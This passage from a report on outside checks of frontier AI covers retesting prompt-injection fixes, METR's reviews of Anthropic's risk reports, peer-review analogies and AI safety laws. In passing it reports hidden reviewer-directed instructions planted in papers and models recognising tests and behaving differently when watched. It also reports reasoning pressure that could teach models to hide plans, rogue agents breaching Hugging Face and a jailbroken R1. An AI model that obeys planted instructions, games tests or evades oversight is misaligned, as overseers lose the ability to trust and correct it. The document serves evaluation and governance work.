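One solution is for the researcher to write 40 variations of the attack, give the developer 20 to work with and keep the other 20 for the retest. She should tell the developer that she is doing this, and share the rest afterwards. The retest should also include attacks that hide the text elsewhere, such as in an email, and ordinary tasks that the fix might have broken. These invented results show how it could turn out:

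| Test | Before the fix | If the model learned only the examples | If it learned the general lesson | If it became too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds with the original page | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack succeeds with the variations kept back | 6% | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attack succeeds through an email | 4% | 4% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Assistant completes a normal order | 98% | 98% | 97% | 60% |

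A developer that tested only the original page would see the same 0% in all three cases and might release any of the versions. If the model learned only the examples, the developer should train it on more varied attacks or protect addresses with safeguards outside the model. The developer would then need new variations for the next retest, because it has already seen the old ones.

After a fix, the tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time. The developer should also keep the attack in its regular tests, since a later update may bring the flaw back.

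According to Burges Salmon, government testers at AISI tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in repeated rounds and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing the products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. Few independent researchers have the access needed for this kind of repeated testing, but a developer can give the person who reported a flaw an early version of the fix and invite them to break it.

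### Publishing the result

On the agreed date, the researcher can publish a description of the flaw, the products and versions she tested, the dates she reported it, and the success rates before and after the fix. If the retest failed or a company never replied, she should say so. Readers who run similar systems need enough detail to test their own, but they rarely need text that an attacker could copy.

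She may also want to prove when she found the flaw without revealing it early. Anthropic does this in its ledger with a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Changing even one character of the document produces a different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the document from its hash. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding first and the details after the disclosure period, so anyone can check that they match. A researcher could likewise post the hash of her report on the day she sends it. A developer that later says it already knew about the flaw could support that claim with a dated hash of its own.

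## What peer review and editorial practice offer, and where the comparison fails

Scientific journals and newspapers have long checked work before publishing it. In peer review, independent experts read a manuscript and advise the journal's editor on whether to publish it. The closest equivalent in AI is an outside review of a developer's risk report, the developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. METR has reviewed several of these reports for Anthropic.

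### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests in this area had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

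METR judged each major claim on three dimensions. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. Agreement covers whether METR believes the claim, taking into account evidence from elsewhere.

METR also graded each problem by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but leaves the main conclusion standing, and a critical issue probably affects the conclusion itself. METR found no critical issues, but it found significant ones in the claims that mattered most:

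| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

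The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

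The wording may also have pushed staff towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told them in the survey that it would use the results to rule a higher danger level in or out, and a label described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It apparently did not contact the people whose answers implied low risk. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Even so, questioning only the employees who gave higher answers is much more likely to lower the estimate than to raise it.

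Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR rated this a significant issue and could find the mistake only because Anthropic had sent it details not in the public report.

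METR doubted that staff could judge the model's effect on their work even with a better questionnaire. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff said on average in informal polls in October 2026 that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

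The argument also had a gap, because AI could speed up research dangerously without the full automation Anthropic had tried to rule out. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research. A single overall verdict would have hidden the fact that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate.

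The review took about seven weeks. METR received the supporting material on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions on 27 April. The original version covers the report as Anthropic had written it. The updated version allows for corrections that METR expected, so it omits the complaint about the miscounted reply and a smaller one that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest" when describing the survey. METR published both and recommends the original. Journal readers usually see only the corrected paper, not the problems reviewers caught.

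Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared.

### How METR's other reviews compare

METR's October 2025 review most resembled a journal's, because both sides revised their texts several times. It covered Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

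One of METR's follow-up questions also led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad plans may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning less useful as a warning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the exercise also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make their reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Anthropic did not accept every objection, and published without waiting to settle the rest.

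METR also reviewed the redactions. It considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good and outweighed the public's interest in openness, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. Journals rarely need such a review because their reviewers and readers normally see the same text.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several supporting claims weak. It worried most that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, which suggested there might be more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

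In both reviews of Opus 4.6, METR relied partly on evidence that existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. If METR had needed to decide before release, it would not have had this evidence, and the same arguments from Anthropic might have led it to a less favourable conclusion or to ask for much more information.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report involved very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part, but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved its methodology, but did not change its conclusions. In November, METR reviewed the section on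 automated research as part of its eleven-week assessment, with access to extensive internal data as well as the private report. A reader who wants to know how much work went into either review therefore has to check its statement of scope and access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model can read a document this long quickly and may notice contradictions that a tired person would miss. But no journal would ask the subject of a paper to judge the paper's accuracy, and Claude's review cannot replace a review by outsiders.

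### How many errors do peer reviewers catch?

Researchers have tested peer reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, was about to publish, and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and the 221 who reviewed it found an average of two of the eight.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with more than 600 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each with nine planted major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the last, and training made little difference.

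If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding an error (2.6 out of 9) and reviewers work independently, three of them together have a 64% chance of finding it. The real figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In the BMJ trial, more than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, while other errors mostly went unnoticed. To find the harder errors, an organiser should therefore choose reviewers with different expertise, including a survey specialist if a risk report depends on a survey.

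In 2014 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, tested whether reviewers agree by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If both committees had accepted 22.5% of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35% of them, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23% of them.

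Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. They found no relationship among accepted papers, but rejected papers that appeared elsewhere tended to earn more citations if they had scored higher. They concluded that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at picking out the best ones. This finding is mildly encouraging for AI safety, where a reviewer mostly needs to recognise a bad argument. It is also a reason to be careful with a single favourable review, because a second team might have reached a different verdict.

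Reviewers also have far more to read. NeurIPS received 1,678 papers in 2014 and 21,575 in 2025, and many qualified reviewers are busy writing their own. Some now have AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which makes software to detect AI-written text, examined about 76,000 reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, another large AI conference, and estimated that AI had written 21% of them entirely.

In July 2025 the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. This is indirect prompt injection, which contestants in red-teaming competitions also use against AI agents. A developer that uses an AI model to review outside submissions, or an evaluator that uses one to read a developer's documents, should assume that some of those texts may contain instructions aimed at the model.

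### What Nature's reviewers changed about DeepSeek-R1

In September 2025 the science journal Nature published a paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nature's news team believed R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and Nature published their comments and the company's replies alongside it.

The reviewers asked for clearer technical details, including what data DeepSeek had used to train the model, and for less language that made the model sound human. They also asked whether R1 had learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models. DeepSeek answered that it had not deliberately trained R1 on those models' reasoning, but the web pages used to train the underlying model could contain text from other AI systems. The published paper also contains much more about safety than DeepSeek's first version. DeepSeek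 rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of an older version of GPT-4o, and said the company's additional filters made it safer.

All this improved the public record, but it came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek had put R1 online in January, and people had downloaded it nearly 11 million times by September. The company had also released an updated version in May, so the paper described a model that many users had stopped using.

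Two weeks after the paper appeared, CAISI published its own tests of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, the May version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI is an American institute comparing American models with a Chinese rival's, so readers may want confirmation from someone else. Nature's reviewers and CAISI were answering different questions. A paper can describe a model honestly and in detail even if the model is easy to misuse, so peer review of the paper does not show that the model is safe.

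### What editors do that reviewers do not

Peer reviewers usually take an author's facts as given and judge the reasoning, while a magazine's fact-checker goes line by line and confirms each fact with documents or the people involved. METR did some of this fact-checking in 2025. After asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR contact other staff privately. METR managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because an employee who has not read the official answer cannot simply repeat it.

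Fact-checkers also need someone to listen to them. In 2014 the American magazine Rolling Stone published a story about a gang rape at the University of Virginia that it later had to withdraw. Columbia University's journalism school, which investigated at the magazine's request, found that a checker had noticed that the reporter never contacted a friend of the alleged victim whose words the story quoted. The checker pressed to make this clear to readers, but her editors were comfortable leaving it out. An evaluator inside an AI company could face the same problem if only the people who want to launch the model hear its doubts.

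Editors can also refuse to publish. Nature rejects more than nine in ten of the papers it receives, which gives its reviewers much of their influence. DeepSeek's researchers could have ignored a blogger's questions about their training data, but ignoring a reviewer's would have risked rejection.

When an error gets through, a newspaper publishes a correction that states what was wrong. AI developers often change the model without publishing one. After Google removed its AI Overviews from two searches about the liver, people who had already seen the misleading answers might still have believed them. Developers could do better than newspapers, which do not know who read a particular story. A chatbot company with stored conversations can often identify the users who received a dangerous answer and send them a correction.

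A retraction withdraws a whole article because readers can no longer rely on it. In May 2020 the medical journal The Lancet published a study of 96,000 hospital patients which reported that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine increased deaths from COVID-19. The World Health Organization paused part of a trial within days. The data came from a small company, Surgisphere, which refused outside reviewers' request for the full data, citing client agreements and confidentiality. Three of the four authors retracted the study 13 days after publication.

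The Lancet's original reviewers had not seen the data either. AI developers may give the same reason Surgisphere gave for refusing access, and it is sometimes legitimate. But the authors concluded that they could no longer vouch for results that nobody could check. An evaluator can likewise withdraw its support for a claim if the developer later refuses to let it check the evidence.

Some newspapers employ a public editor, who investigates readers' complaints and criticises the paper in its own pages. The New York Times created the post in 2003 after discovering that one of its reporters had invented and copied material. Its first public editor, Daniel Okrent, had a fixed term, and the editors did not control what he wrote. In a 2004 column, he criticised the paper's reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

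METR's embedded team at Anthropic resembles a public editor more than a peer reviewer. It works inside the organisation, chooses what to criticise and, under the October 2026 agreement, can publish without the company's approval. It also shares the public editor's main weakness, which is that the organisation can end the role. The New York Times abolished its public editor in 2017, and its publisher argued that readers on the internet had taken over the job. The Guardian gives its readers' editor more protection, because only the trust that owns the newspaper can dismiss them. An AI developer could similarly promise its evaluators a fixed term that its executives cannot shorten.

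### Can the public do the checking?

Wikipedia is the best-known case of readers correcting a published work. In December 2005 Nature asked experts to compare its science articles with those of Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs of articles, the experts found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Britannica called the study fatally flawed, partly because some reviewers had seen only extracts from its articles, but Nature stood by it.

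Even on Nature's figures, Wikipedia was somewhat less accurate than the professional encyclopaedia, but it was impressive that volunteers had come so close. They could also use the experts' list of errors to correct the articles straight away. But open correction works only if somebody checks the article. Earlier that year, an anonymous user had added a false claim to the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, linking him to the murder of President Kennedy, and it stayed there for about four months.

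The same thing can happen with software. In April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, a free program that protects connections to websites, announced a flaw that had been in its public code for more than two years. The flaw, called Heartbleed, let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. By one estimate, about half a million websites were vulnerable. The programmer Eric Raymond had written that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and OpenSSL seemed to have plenty of reviewers because its code was public and much of the internet depended on it.

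OpenSSL had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Millions of people used the program, but hardly anyone had the time, skill and responsibility to check it. After Heartbleed, large technology companies began paying for work on it and similar projects.

Open AI models are harder to check this way than Wikipedia or OpenSSL. A programmer can read the faulty lines of a program, but a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read through for mistakes. People mostly have to test the model's behaviour, and if they find a flaw, they cannot correct it for everyone the way they could on Wikipedia.

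Open correction works better on developers' documents. cheema needed only the published document to notice that Anthropic's wording left it unclear how often Claude Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test. But it is hard to find enough readers. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and almost all new material. A foundation that wants more public scrutiny could pay a few specialists to read each report closely, as the technology companies did for OpenSSL's code.

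### Where the comparison fails

| Question | Journal article | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block the release? | The editor, though the author can try another journal | Usually only the developer |
| Do reviewers see the data? | Often not | Only what the developer shows them |
| Does it stay the same after review? | Yes, apart from marked corrections | Often not |
| Does it behave differently when watched? | No | It may |
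| Can the publisher recall it? | It can mark the article as retracted, but copies remain | Yes, if the model runs on the developer's servers; no, if people have downloaded it |

An AI developer is author, editor and publisher at once. METR could criticise Anthropic's February report but could not stop Anthropic from publishing it or offering the model, whereas Anthropic could have stopped METR's review. The developer may also edit what the reviewer writes. METR's summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2 appeared in November in Anthropic's document on the model. METR (2026) discloses that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR approved the final text. An author who could edit a referee's report would have an advantage, even if the referee had to approve the final version.

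Reviewers can find much more when they have access to the data. John Carlisle, an editor at the medical journal Anaesthesia, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. He found false data in 2% of the trials where he had only the manuscript, but in 44% of those where he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's results. The journal was more likely to ask for spreadsheets when it was already suspicious, so the comparison exaggerates the effect. Still, some of the false data would have been almost impossible to spot in a table of averages.

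METR often sees more evidence than a journal's reviewers do, but its readers may see less than a journal's readers. In its November assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Scientists can sometimes make up for a bad peer review by repeating the experiment after publication, but outsiders can't recheck an assessment this way if they never receive the evidence.

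A published article stays the same unless the journal announces a correction, so a favourable review still applies to what people read. But a developer can change a model, its safeguards or its instructions at any time. METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, and its observations dated from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before they were published. A developer that cites a review should therefore say what has changed since.

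A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, a problem that does not arise when reviewing a manuscript. This was a significant concern for METR in both of its sabotage reviews, and more careful reading cannot solve it.

Some AI developers can withdraw a flawed model more completely than a journal can withdraw a paper. The Lancet could not remove its hydroxychloroquine study from doctors' memories or computers. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, although it could not undo the advice the model had already given. The developer of a downloadable model such as R1 cannot recall it once people have copies. A company that hosts its own model can therefore reasonably leave some review until after launch, if it monitors the model and is prepared to withdraw it, but a company that releases the parameters should finish the important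 reviews before release.

### Which practices to copy

The most useful practice to borrow may be review before the results exist. Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of the gap may come from researchers choosing registered reports for riskier ideas, but the gap suggests that ordinary publication hides many disappointing results.

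If METR had reviewed Anthropic's survey before staff answered it, Anthropic could have taken a few minutes to add an option below 50%. By the time METR saw the questions, it could only report that the answers were too vague. A developer and a reviewer could agree in advance on the questions, the number of participants, the rules for following up and the result that would count as a warning. This would reveal no trade secrets that the reviewer won't see anyway.

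Planted errors would also work well in AI. A developer could give reviewers a copy of a risk report with ten deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong count or a test result from the wrong model, and give a list of the mistakes to someone outside the review team. If the reviewers found only three of the ten, readers would know not to treat the reviewers' silence on a claim as approval. The reviewers should know that the copy contains mistakes, and the developer must correct them before publishing.

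Two teams could review the most important claims separately and compare their grades only at the end, as the NeurIPS committees did. This would double the work, so it makes sense only for a few claims, such as the one on which the decision to release a model depends. If one team grades the reasoning as sufficient and the other finds a critical issue, the developer learns of an important disagreement that a single review would not have revealed.

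Developers should also let reviewers publish their original comments along with the developer's replies, as Nature did for R1. For example, METR's February review has two versions. The updated one describes the risk report more accurately, but readers who saw only that version would have had a less accurate picture of how carefully Anthropic had prepared the report.

Journals often keep reviewers' names secret so that reviewers can criticise powerful colleagues without fear. This practice suits AI models badly because few people can review a leading model, and many of them have friends at a developer or have worked for it or taken its money, so readers need to know who they are. If a reviewer fears retaliation, a better protection is a contract that guarantees payment and access until the work is finished, whatever the reviewer concludes.

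## Which laws, agreements and public bodies require or supply outside checks

Journal reviewers have influence because an editor can reject the paper, but few of the arrangements that bring outsiders into AI companies give anyone a similar power. A law binds developers whether or not they agree to it. Without one, a developer can break a pledge and suffer some embarrassment, rewrite its own policy, or decline a government's offer to test its model. As of December 2026, the European Union and three American states have laws on outside checks or safety disclosure that apply to the largest developers or soon will. Only Illinois's law will require a yearly audit, starting in 2028.

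### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, but the act lets them do all the testing themselves. They must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

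The demand for outside evaluators comes from the act's code of practice. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test each model, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the outside evaluation if they can show that the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

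Both exceptions are reasonable, since few organisations can do this work and a minor update may not need it. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, and a company that offers poor access or only a week's notice may find no qualified reviewer willing to do the work.

The AI Office receives the developer's report on the model, with any outside evaluations or the reason there were none. The public may get only a summary. If the AI Office is dissatisfied, the Commission can demand more information, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the act still binds it, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

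### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue must also have exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

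A large developer has to publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

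The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the state laws, the company describes its own commitment, and neither state requires an audit. A company that rarely uses outsiders can comply by saying so. Readers can still compare that description with other companies' descriptions.

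California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million under the EU's act.

New York is still setting up its system. Its new technology office opened a registration website on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California may go further. In September, after the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the state published its next steps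 towards mandatory standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Until that work produces binding rules, SB 53 sets developers' duties in California.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audit

Illinois copied most of its law from California and New York but added an audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party for an audit each year from 1 January 2028. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the requirement as part of a shift from transparency to verification.

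The auditor must have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator that accepts free tokens would qualify. The developer still chooses the auditor and may pay it, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

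Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. In a report signed by the lead auditor, they must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, explain their method and disclose conflicts of interest.

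Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also normally get the redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions and must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. But the act does not require the auditor to say whether the redactions were justified or whether they affect the conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows METR to do this, and AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, partly requires it.

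The audit covers compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. An auditor might check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported the results truthfully and gave someone senior the authority to act on them. The act does not require the auditor to test the model, and a developer could get a clean report by fully following a weak framework.

A bad report doesn't stop a release either. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company the audit rule covers has annual revenue just over $500 million, so $3 million is about 0.6% of that, and it is trivial for the leading developers. A company would probably worry more about a published report that it broke its own safety rules than about the fine.

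### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Because an annual audit will not catch everything, the laws also require developers to report the worst incidents. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the reporting period begins when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Illinois also accepts reports from the public.

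*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explains that OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without triggering California's duty to report because of how a "critical safety incident" is defined. Loss of control of a model and theft of its parameters count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nobody suggests that the breach came near the $1 billion damage threshold. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the developer must first judge.

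The EU code is broader than state laws that require a report only after someone is injured. Its signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody was hurt. Aviation regulators collect reports of near-misses because these are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. Those state laws will produce very few reports that anyone could learn from.

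The public will see even fewer of these reports. New York exempts them from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and Illinois does the same. Illinois will publish anonymous, combined information once a year from 2029. Some secrecy is sensible, because a report may describe a weakness the developer has not fixed. Keeping the same report from another state's regulator is harder to justify. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

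Officials may also hear about a problem from an employee. Illinois law forbids developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that the company has hidden a test result would not qualify. An embedded evaluator from METR apparently would not either, because the developer does not employ them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month on the investigation.

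California's protection has the same limit. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Employees who aren't covered may have to rely on general employment law, such as New York's, which protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Outside researchers mostly depend on companies' own safe harbours.

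### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. CAISI gets access to American models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and agreed to let it test major models before and after release. CAISI tells the developer what it finds and decides what to publish. It can test models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, without the developer's permission.

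In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that he had called off an earlier signing in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. According to PPC Land, the draft proposed 90 days for the review, and the signed order allows 30. Thirty days include about 21 working days, so testers who had a model for the whole period would just have the 20 business days that are enough for most evaluations under the EU code.

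Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand a model either, so Anthropic was able to release Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. AISI publishes more than CAISI, including methods, trend reports and the account of its own failed test. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the developer, warn ministers and publish its findings, but it cannot delay the release.

Government testers have some influence that private ones lack. AISI can get a warning to a head of government within a day, which few evaluators can do. On 29 November it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day.

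Burnham's government has put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of that will go to testing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

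*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the two-page accord. Companies should have internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including controls to stop them hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

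This is close to how large companies organise their financial controls. It addresses a weakness in embedded evaluation by giving the outsider a way to reach people who are not trying to launch the model. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

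The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
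| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If a company hires one on the last permitted day, the auditor will have a month before the board committee first meets, and the standards for the controls may not exist until the end of that month. The committee will therefore probably have little audit evidence to discuss at that meeting.

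The administration's statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the auditor will "monitor model safety". That could mean anything from reading a company's test reports to working inside the company all year. Neither the statement nor Mascellino's account mentions a minimum level of access, rules on who may serve as an auditor, or publication of the results. Companies could address these points themselves by publishing each auditor's contract terms, as Anthropic did in outline for METR.

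The task force is also planning a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover much more than the state laws do. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate delayed notification, but that its first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force has 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

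### The Manchester Compact

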